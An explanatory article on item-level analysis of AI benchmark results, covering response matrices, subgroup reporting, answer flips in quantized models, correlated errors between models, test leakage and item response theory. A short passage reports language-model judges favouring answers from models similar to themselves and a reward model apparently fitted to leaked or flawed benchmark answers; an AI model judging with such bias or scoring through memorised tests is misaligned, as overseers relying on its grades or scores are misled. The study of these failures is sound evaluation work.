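# Instance-level analysis of AI systems as an alternative to aggregate benchmark scores

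## Test items, average scores and the table of right and wrong answers

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines it as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, meaning a set of test cases and a rule for marking the answers. Each test case, such as a question, an image to classify or a program to repair, is called an item, or in many papers an instance. Evaluators often report one number per benchmark, the share of items that a system got right, and readers compare systems by that number. Instance-level analysis uses the individual answers to examine which items a system gets right or wrong, and what the pattern shows about the system and the test.

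Much of instance-level analysis comes from educational testing, where examiners have long studied single questions as well as total marks. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied one part of it to machine learning in two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and *Decoding machine learning benchmarks* (2020) cites both. Researchers still disagree about how much of this method AI evaluation needs and whether the plain average score is good enough.

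### From items to an average

Most AI evaluations follow the same steps, which Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues describe in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023). Evaluators choose tasks relevant to the system's intended use and give the system multiple items from each. They score every answer, for instance 1 for a correctly classified image and 0 for a wrong one. Some fields score speed, quality of output or total reward instead. The evaluators then combine the item scores into one or a few figures, such as percentage accuracy.

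A language model receives each item as a prompt, and evaluators must decide how to word it, which settings to use and how to grade the reply. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, treats these decisions as part of the evaluation protocol and recommends recording them. Multiple-choice items are easy to grade because a program can compare the chosen option with the official answer. For open-ended items, evaluators often use a second language model to grade the replies according to a written scheme, and the guide recommends comparing a sample of its grades with those of human graders.

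Such decisions can change the average considerably. The model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues report in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) that the gap came from evaluators using different software packages to run the test.

A language model may also answer the same item differently on different occasions, even at settings that should remove the randomness. NAAIMES therefore recommends several trials per item. An evaluator can combine the trials into one item score by taking the mean, taking the majority answer, or counting the item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds (a rule known as pass@k). Unlike the majority rule, pass@k rewards a system that succeeds occasionally.

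Once each of the *N* items has a score $x_j$, the usual summary is the mean:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j$$

An aggregate score is any single number that summarises many items in this way. Burnell and colleagues criticise the reliance on such scores but acknowledge that they are informative at a glance and make systems easy to compare.

The same average score can be used to estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different draw of items might have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly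 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The response matrix

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) arranges the results of running several systems on the same items as a response matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per item. The entry $x_{ij}$ is 1 if system *i* answered item *j* correctly and 0 otherwise. Adding up row *i* gives the system's sum score, $S_i = \sum_j x_{ij}$, and dividing that by the number of items gives its average score. Statistical methods for instance-level analysis start from this table, whether the aim is to find faulty items or to estimate what a system can do.

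The matrix below is invented. Items 1 to 3 test arithmetic, and items 4 to 6 test reading comprehension.

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Column average | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25% | |

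The row averages rank A first, B and C equal second, and D last, but they don't show how good any of the four systems is in absolute terms. Burden illustrates this in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) with two systems that score 80% and 50%. The first is probably better, but if the items were trivially easy, neither may be much good.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses an item's column average as its difficulty index, although a larger value means an easier item. For these four systems, item 5 is the easiest and item 6 is the hardest, but other systems could give different figures. Item 5 doesn't distinguish between the four systems, because all of them solved it.

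B and C both score 67%, and only the full table shows that they fail on entirely different items. B misses items 3 and 6, and C misses items 2 and 4. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives a formula that explains why the averages don't show this. The gap between two averages equals $G - L$, where *G* (gains) is the fraction of items that the first system gets right and the second gets wrong, and *L* (losses) is the reverse. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. For B and C, gains and losses are both two sixths, so the gap is zero even though the systems differ on four of the six items.

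System A leads both B and C by 17 percentage points, and the formula distinguishes these two leads as well. A has one gain and no losses against B, because it solves every item B solves plus item 3. Against C, it has two gains and one loss, the loss being item 6, which only C solves. Only C would therefore be useful as a second system to catch A's mistakes, and the row averages don't show this.

Item 6 is odd in a different way, in that the best system fails it and a middling one passes. A standard check is to correlate the systems' scores on an item with their totals on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies this check to real benchmarks. In the invented matrix, the correlation is 0.82 for item 1 and −0.26 for item 6, but four systems are far too few for either number to mean much. On a large matrix, a value near or below zero is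 a reason to re-examine the item.

Real matrices vary widely in size. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built on difficult patient cases, includes a pass-or-fail grid of 7 systems by 32 cases, which is small enough to read by eye; every system failed 11 of the cases. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses up to 192 language models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. In its matrix, a 1 marks the response that the benchmark rewards. The paper excludes unanswered items and items on which all the models scored the same, which leaves 5,067 for analysis.

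A table of ones and zeros does not record which wrong answer a system gave. In *ClinEdge*, a majority of the systems picked the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, so a second system would often have confirmed the first one's error. A single 0 or 1 also does not show whether a system would do the same again. NIST reports a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one made of word problems about small tables of data and the other of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems, where more of the variation was between questions, than on the logic task. To detect this difference, an evaluator needs repeated trials, with a success rate in each cell instead of one result.

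### Three levels of reporting

Evaluators can publish the results in this table at three levels of detail: one overall score per system, a score for each subgroup of items, or the result on each item.

Many benchmarks are already divided into subgroups. Reuel, Chim and colleagues note in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) that MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is divided into subjects such as algebra, number theory and geometry, which differ in difficulty. Safety tests often report scores by risk category. The usual flat record of model, benchmark and score omits these divisions, so the researchers propose that every published score include a path down to the subset and scoring rule behind it. In the invented matrix, System D scores 67% in reading, the same as A, B and C, but 0% in arithmetic. Its overall score of 33% does not show that its whole deficit is in arithmetic.

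Subgroup scores are still averages over fewer items. B and C each score 67% in arithmetic and 67% in reading, so they tie in both subgroups as well as overall. Scores for subgroups named after a skill have the same limitation. Burden gives the example of B-suite, a set of tests for systems that learn from reward. Its makers labelled each task with the capabilities it required, such as exploration, and scored each capability by aggregating results over the tasks with that label.

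An overall score that averages group scores also depends on how the items are grouped. If the makers of the invented benchmark put item 6 in a group of its own and reported the mean of the three group scores, B would get 56% and C 72%, with every answer unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one model to average scores from many benchmarks, acknowledges a similar weakness: dividing one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight. The researchers would have preferred to use results on individual questions, but for many benchmarks they could find only averages.

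Results for each item avoid the problem because a reader can use them to compute the overall score and any breakdown, including ones the evaluator never thought of. The item results cannot be recovered from the averages alone. Every benchmark run produces the items, test conditions, responses and scores, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding them once they have the aggregate. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs, reasoning that summary statistics are useful for headline comparisons but not sufficient alone. Keeping logs is a weaker demand than publishing them. In the shared format that Batzner and colleagues designed, one file holds the aggregate results and an optional companion file holds the prompts, outputs and scores for each item. By May 2026 their public collection contained more than 200,000 aggregate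 results.

### Four views on what to report

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to publish every recorded result for each system on each item, along with information about the items, so that other researchers can run their own analyses.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* takes a second view, that evaluators should estimate each system's ability with item response theory. This family of statistical models from educational testing estimates test takers' abilities and the properties of test items together.

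A third approach is to rate what each item demands of a system, without using any system's results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is the main statement of this approach. *Scales++* (2025) adopts it, using a language model to rate each item from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation.

The fourth view is that the average should be kept. It relies on a claim in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the ranking of models is a benchmark's main result, because rankings, unlike accuracy figures, carry over from one dataset to another.

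## The case for publishing results item by item

In an April 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues argued that researchers should publish AI evaluation results for each test item. They were concerned with systems for uses such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, where a failure can be devastating. Anyone deciding whether such a system is safe needs to predict how it will perform in a particular situation, and an average over many situations predicts this poorly. Item-level results would allow a closer look, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

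### What an average can leave out

One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru broke down its results and showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

These figures also show how much an average depends on the choice of items. If $w_g$ is the share of items that come from group *g*, and $a_g$ is the system's accuracy on that group, then

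$$\text{average} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

The same classifier would score 99.2% if tested only on lighter-skinned men and 65.5% if tested only on darker-skinned women.

The weights in an aggregate score are often accidental. BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its leaderboard averaged all the tasks, so one about understanding sports counted as much as one about causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues complain that researchers seldom explain such choices, although the conclusions depend on them.

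A system can also get a high average score for the wrong reason. One image classifier was excellent at sorting pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse", but it relied on the background and on watermarks naming the image's source. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Such a system would fail on pictures without the familiar cues.

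An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six human radiologists, but a case-by-case comparison showed that it missed some cancers that all six had detected. The researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital that knew only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, whereas the case records would give it a reason to use both.

These examples call for different amounts of disclosure. For the face classifier, subgroup scores would have been enough if the evaluators had thought to group by skin type and sex. The cancer example requires the system's and each radiologist's result on every case. For the image classifier, a full table of right and wrong answers would not have been enough, because readers also need to know which pictures carried a watermark.

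### Four guidelines and a survey

Burnell and colleagues turn the argument into four guidelines for researchers and organisations:

1. Break performance down by the features of the problem that researchers expect, or have shown, to affect it. Explain any decision to combine scores, and describe the analyses behind the reported results.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the items systematically on important features, and annotate the items with those features.
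3. Publish all recorded results for each system on each item. Besides success or failure, these may include response times, rewards, and a partial or full trace of what the system did.
4. Publish information about each test item, including its label and all its annotated features.

The third guideline is useful even where nobody has followed the second, because other researchers can work out features themselves if they can obtain the test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, an older set of reading tests. One task, meant to test simple deduction, states which animals are afraid of which, says that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers sorted the items into three groups according to which models tended to get them right, and found that the groups largely matched the correct answer. All 240 items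 with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Success therefore seems to have depended partly on which animal a model was inclined to name. The test's makers had no reason to report scores by answer word, so subgroup averages would probably never have revealed this.

To show how rare item-level data are, Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully report their evaluation results. The figure comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), a survey of how well AI papers document their experiments. The survey examined 400 papers, 100 each from IJCAI 2013, IJCAI 2016, AAAI 2014 and AAAI 2016, of which 325 reported empirical work. It recorded whether each paper shared its training data, source code and results, among other things. "Results" meant the actual output of the experiment,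 such as the classes or decisions that a system produced, which is close to an item-level record.

The 4% figure comes from two conference series held before language models became the main subject of evaluation, and the papers were seven to ten years old when *Science* printed it. It is good evidence that AI researchers had no habit of sharing item results in the mid-2010s, but it doesn't show how common the practice is now. In the same survey, 49% of papers shared some data, so researchers then were far more willing to share the inputs to their experiments than the results.

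### Answers that change while the average stays put

Compressed language models offer a direct test of whether models with equal average scores behave the same way. Developers often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores its internal numbers at lower precision, using 8 or 4 bits for each instead of 16. As evidence that quantization has done no harm, they usually report that accuracy on standard benchmarks has barely changed.

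In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of quantized models with those of the 16-bit originals one by one. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmark tasks, mainly using chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but under five of the six schemes many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of the total.

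With gains $G$ and losses $L$ as defined earlier, the change in accuracy is $G - L$ and the flip rate is $G + L$. A compressed model that gains 6% of the items and loses another 6% has the same accuracy as before but a flip rate of 12%. The flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by a further 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tasks.

The near balance between gains and losses is surprising, because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one in three changes to a wrong answer would make it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the difference between the probabilities it assigns to its first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Compression changes the probabilities slightly,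 which is more likely to reverse the order of two options that were already close. Under one 4-bit scheme, the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers typically become correct, so gains and losses are roughly equal.

Whether users would notice is less certain. The researchers gave the models MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversational questions, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 uncompressed and between 6.80 and 7.23 in its six compressed forms. But a smaller Llama 2 model rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one compression scheme, which they attribute to noise in the grading, and noise of that size could also account for some of the drops. They also read the replies and found them clearly worse, for instance at following instructions, though they call this judgement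 subjective. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, and say accuracy may be sufficient if the intended use closely resembles the benchmark.

An evaluator who blames flips on compression also needs to know how often results differ when the model hasn't changed. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of language model evaluations, and compared the scores with the official records item by item. About 92% of the item scores agreed on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, and random variation in the models' replies could explain the disagreements.

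Other differences came from faults in the evaluation. In a test of synthetic reasoning problems, the official records contained empty replies from the Pythia models, each scored zero, while the reruns produced real replies with low but nonzero scores. In a test of matching product descriptions, the two runs followed the same procedure but used different examples because the software had put the rows of data in a different order. With only the averages, the researchers would have seen that the two scores disagreed but had little evidence of why.

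### Systems that fail together

Someone who wants a second system to catch the mistakes of the first needs to know whether the two fail on the same items. Simply counting agreements is misleading, since two accurate systems agree on most items because both are usually right. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction for this, which they called error consistency. If the accuracies of the two systems are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their errors are independent, the expected share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is

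$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

An error consistency of 0 means the systems agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items. In the invented matrix from the previous section, systems B and C agree on only two of the six items (33%), compared with the 56% expected by chance given their accuracies, so their error consistency is −0.5. Systems A and B differ on a single item, and their error consistency is 0.57.

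Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure in two ways. Their version treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of just its top choice. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities:

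$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here the inner sum runs over the options *o* of item *j*. The chance level now depends on $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and on the number of options $n_j$ in each item:

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_j-1}$$

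The final step is the same as for error consistency. The researchers applied the measure to 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, using two multiple-choice benchmarks. They divided the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, including within individual subject categories.

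*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses the records of 349 models on 12,032 questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM.

| Source of records | Average agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random level |
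|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| HELM | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

The random level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. On the Hugging Face data, other things being equal, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

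Even unrelated systems would share more errors than the random level, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Wrong official answers could also help explain why shared errors rise with accuracy, since strong models that agree on the true answer would all be marked as making the same error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used item records to find many wrong official answers in seven benchmarks. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained their trend and found that they made only a slight difference, but this does not show how much of the shared error comes from wrong official answers.

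Even so, similarity between models matters in practice when one language model judges another's answers, because the judge will mark any mistakes they share as correct. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions with official answers, at 51% against 41%. After adjusting for accuracy, the study found that all nine judges favoured models similar to themselves.

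Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random from the set, around 20% got none. Competent recruiters should agree to some extent, since many of them would reject a weak application, but a firm's accuracy figure would not show how much its rejections overlap with those of other firms.

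In the breast cancer study, radiologists giving a second opinion caught cases that the AI system missed, but these two papers suggest that a second language model will often repeat the first one's error. Averages don't show either result. Goel's and Kim's analyses also needed the models' actual answers, not just whether each was right or wrong, which is a reason to publish full outputs, as the third guideline recommends. Goel and colleagues thank Hugging Face for the public item records, which they say enabled their work.

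### The cost of annotation and the risk of chance findings

Burnell and colleagues concede that annotating every item can be laborious, and that choosing which features to annotate takes time and expertise. They suggest using statistical or machine learning methods to search for features that predict performance. Publishing the raw records lets other researchers share this work, but they will still miss any feature that nobody has recorded or can derive from the item.

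A more basic difficulty is that scores on small groups of items are imprecise. If a system's true success rate is 80%, a random sample of 1,000 items will usually measure it to within about 2.5 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 items, the margin is about 11 points, so a score of 70% would be weak evidence of a problem. The *Science* article proposes larger and more varied benchmarks as a remedy, but these cost money.

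Anyone who looks at enough subgroups will also find an apparent difference by chance. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated breakdowns, each with a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. Open records make these precautions harder to enforce, because many people can search the same table and report only what they find. But with open records, others can also expose false alarms more easily by looking for the same pattern in other systems or in a different benchmark.

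Publishing results item by item also takes work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators only have to convert, check and upload answers they already have. Pooling the records of many groups takes more effort, and someone has to maintain the storage. The alternative is for others to run the tests again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing just the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting failed attempts, repeated runs or expensive tests of models working as agents.

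### Leaked test items, privacy and trade secrets

A more serious objection is that publishing items may ruin the test. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes the test items and their answers, a model can score well by remembering them, and its score no longer measures how it would handle new questions. Burnell and colleagues barely discuss this risk, although they ask evaluators in their fourth guideline to release the label of every item.

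*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* responds that secrecy also causes problems. Developers cannot filter test items out of their training data without knowing what the items are, and outsiders cannot check for leakage without access to items and responses. The paper also accepts compromises, including private test sets, access for verified researchers, and publication after a fixed delay.

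Land and Bikel's comparison of 114 models on benchmarks for judging answers shows what such checks can turn up. They identified items whose official answer was probably wrong. A model that works out its own answers should often disagree with a wrong official one. One reward model, a type of model that developers train to score other models' replies, agreed with the suspect answers 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. Leakage would explain this, but so would development choices that fitted the model too closely to the benchmark, and response records alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

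The filtering argument holds only if developers want to keep test items out of their training data. Publication makes leakage easier when a developer is careless or wants a higher score, and detecting the leakage afterwards does not repair the benchmark. Delaying publication protects the items while they are in use, when protection matters most, but it also postpones outside scrutiny.

The objection applies less to the scores than to the items. An evaluator can publish a table that lists items by number and records which systems got each one right, without printing the questions. Readers can use the table to count flips, gains and losses, or to calculate error consistency, but they need the items themselves to discover that a classifier relies on watermarks or that an official answer is wrong. The objection applies partly to full replies, because they often repeat parts of the question.

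The *Science* article concedes in one sentence that privacy sometimes prevents evaluators from releasing item results, but it offers medicine and psychology as hopeful examples of fields where researchers share data despite considerable privacy problems. For a test built from patient records, publishing scores with a few broad features of each case would reveal less than publishing the cases, though a rare combination of features may still identify someone.

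The article is weaker on commercial secrecy. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to a discovery. The article proposes incentives for academics, such as citable identifiers for published results, reporting rules at journals and conferences, and conditions on research grants. None of these applies to a company that pays for its own research and does not need a journal, and the article proposes mainly encouragement for companies.

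### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The *Science* article cited HELM as proof that open records were feasible, since its makers had released item results for a variety of models across the whole benchmark. Two larger collections now build on such sources. One of them, OpenEval, accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* and contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

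The other is Every Eval Ever, the repository that Batzner and colleagues describe. It began in February 2026, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research network that runs it. By May it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had come in 31 formats. Contributors can use programs that convert the output of HELM and two other common evaluation packages into the shared format, including item results where the original logs contain them. The project never deletes or overwrites an accepted record. If two groups report different scores for the same model, it keeps both, along with what is known about how each group ran the test.

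In the repository, 98% of rows don't name the service or platform that ran the model. Even when each of the 31 formats counts equally, only 23% of rows on average give the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Batzner and colleagues made most fields optional so that they could include older and incomplete results. This made the repository much larger than a strict standard would have allowed, but many of its scores are hard to compare. The researchers say that standardised item-level data remain rare in evaluation reports.

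*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for language model benchmarks, calls for error analysis but not for the publication of item-level results. Its checklist tells benchmark makers to analyse common failures by reading and counting them, and to investigate whether failures correlate with anything other than the skill being tested. If models failed a mathematics benchmark mainly because of its answer format, for example, its makers should report this and consider changing the format. However, readers cannot check the makers' interpretation of the failures without the item-level results.

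AI companies hold the most detailed results on their own models, but Batzner and colleagues name leaderboards and evaluation websites as the main sources of shared records. They also warn that laboratories may leave out important settings for proprietary systems. Published averages lack the detail outsiders would need to reproduce NIST's analysis of repeated attempts at the same question.

The European Union's main rule on the subject is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's website, the safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign it promise to write a report on each such model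 before putting it on the market. The report must cover all results of evaluations that bear on systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

Measure 7.3 of the Code requires providers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, along with any other records that materially inform their understanding of a risk. The purpose is to let others interpret the results independently, but five samples allow only a limited check. If a particular kind of failure affects one item in ten, a random sample of five will miss it 59% of the time.

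The provider submits the report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules, and may do so through a secure channel instead of a public link. Companies can therefore disclose item-level material without showing it to competitors or adding it to the public text on which future models train. However, independent researchers may never see the samples. Under Measure 7.3, only the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample afterwards.

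## How item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) summarises a full response matrix by estimating each system's ability instead of averaging its results. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, define a classifier's ability by the difficulty of the instances it can solve. By this definition, a classifier that solves every easy item and none of the hard ones may be less able than one that solves most of the easy items and some of the hard ones.

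Item response theory models evaluate an item by how well it separates strong systems from weak ones, which the item's average score doesn't measure. Suppose 10% of classifiers solve an item. If they are the best classifiers in the set, the item is a useful test of ability, but if they are a random tenth, their success may be noise.

Item response theory (IRT) estimates ability and difficulty together because each is defined in terms of the other. Able systems are those that solve hard items, and hard items are those that only able systems solve. IRT models the chance of a correct answer as a function of one number for the system and up to four for the item, and fits these numbers to the whole table of results.

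### From one parameter to four

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If system *i* has ability $\theta_i$ and item *j* has difficulty $b_j$, the chance of a right answer is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The chance that a system answers an item correctly depends only on the difference between the system's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% when it is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

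*py-irt* (Lalor and Rodriguez, 2022), which describes software for fitting such models, gives an example in which classifiers had to label phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. One of the easiest phrases was "The stupidest, most insulting movie of 2002's first quarter", with a difficulty of −2.46. One of the hardest, at 2.05, was a favourable remark that used the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. Under the Rasch formula, a classifier of ability 0 has a 92% chance of labelling the first correctly and an 11% chance of labelling the second correctly.

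A graph of the chance of success on one item against ability is its item characteristic curve. In the Rasch model all these curves have the same S shape, and difficulty only moves them left or right. The two-parameter model also lets them differ in steepness, by adding a discrimination $a_j$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The curve's slope is $a_j/4$ where ability equals difficulty. As ability goes from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above, the chance of success rises from 38% to 62% for an item with a discrimination of 0.5, and from 12% to 88% for an item with a discrimination of 2. If $a_j$ were negative, the curve would fall, so weaker systems would do better on the item.

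In *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), a classic account of these models, the statistician Allan Birnbaum examined whether items differ in discrimination. He correlated success on each question with the total score in five tests taken by 3,805 people. Even without the top and bottom 5% of questions, the correlations ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, a far wider range than sampling error could explain.

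Items in AI benchmarks vary at least as much. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted a separate two-parameter model to each MMLU subject. The average discrimination was 1.93 for high school government and politics but 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. Most of their data came from an archived leaderboard, and the mathematics questions might discriminate better among stronger models.

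Multiple-choice items raise another difficulty, because a system that knows nothing will still get some of them right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing parameter $c_j$, the chance of success at very low ability:

$$P_{ij} = c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Birnbaum explains the formula by supposing that the test taker either knows the answer or guesses. A guess is right with probability $c_j$, which would be 0.2 for a blind choice among five options. He adds that the formula may fit well even if this assumption is false. In practice, the curve's lower limit can differ from one divided by the number of options, for instance because some wrong options are tempting.

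Martínez-Plumed and colleagues illustrate the model with an item that has *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1. The probability of a correct answer starts near 10% at low ability, reaches 55% at an ability of 3, and then approaches 100%. Because the model includes guessing, the difficulty marks the ability at which this probability is halfway between *c* and 100%, instead of the ability at which it is 50%. The slope of the curve at that point is $a(1-c)/4$, or 0.45.

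A fourth parameter, $d_j$, lowers the top of the curve:

$$P_{ij} = c_j + \frac{d_j-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A ceiling below 1 allows for items that even an excellent system may fail, such as an ambiguous question or one with a wrong official answer. Lalor and Rodriguez include a version with a ceiling but no guessing, which Rodriguez and others had proposed in 2021 for unanswerable questions. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a conference tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), uses a ceiling of 0.95 in its curves. The table applies that ceiling to the item from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues and shows how each parameter changes the chance of success.

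| Model | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch (*b* = 3) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Two parameters (*a* = 2) | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Three parameters (*c* = 0.1) | 12% | 21% | 55% | 89% | 98% |
| Four parameters (*d* = 0.95) | 12% | 20% | 53% | 85% | 93% |

At an ability of 1, the Rasch model and the three-parameter model both give a 12% chance of a correct answer, the Rasch model because its curve is shallow and the three-parameter model because it allows for guessing. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs systems with a wide range of abilities. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, an introduction from the American testing organisation ETS, notes that the three-parameter model needs more data than the two-parameter model and tends to give very similar results.

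### What the formulas assume

All four formulas give each system a single ability. Livingston explains that anyone who knew this number would know everything about the test taker's chance of answering any item correctly. Real tests rarely meet this condition exactly. A history test may cover government, technology and the arts, and some people will be better at one than another. Livingston considers such a test close enough for IRT to work. For tests that aren't close enough, statisticians have developed models with several abilities.

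The models also assume that, once ability is given, a system's answers to different items are independent. Across a whole set of systems, success on one item will usually go with success on another, because strong systems tend to solve both. Among systems of exactly equal ability, this association should disappear. The probability of a whole row of answers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is then a simple product:

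$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid \theta) = \prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_j}\,[1-P_j(\theta)]^{1-x_j}$$

Several questions about one passage can break this assumption, because a system that misreads the passage may miss them all. The model would then count each miss as separate evidence and understate the uncertainty in its estimate of the system's ability.

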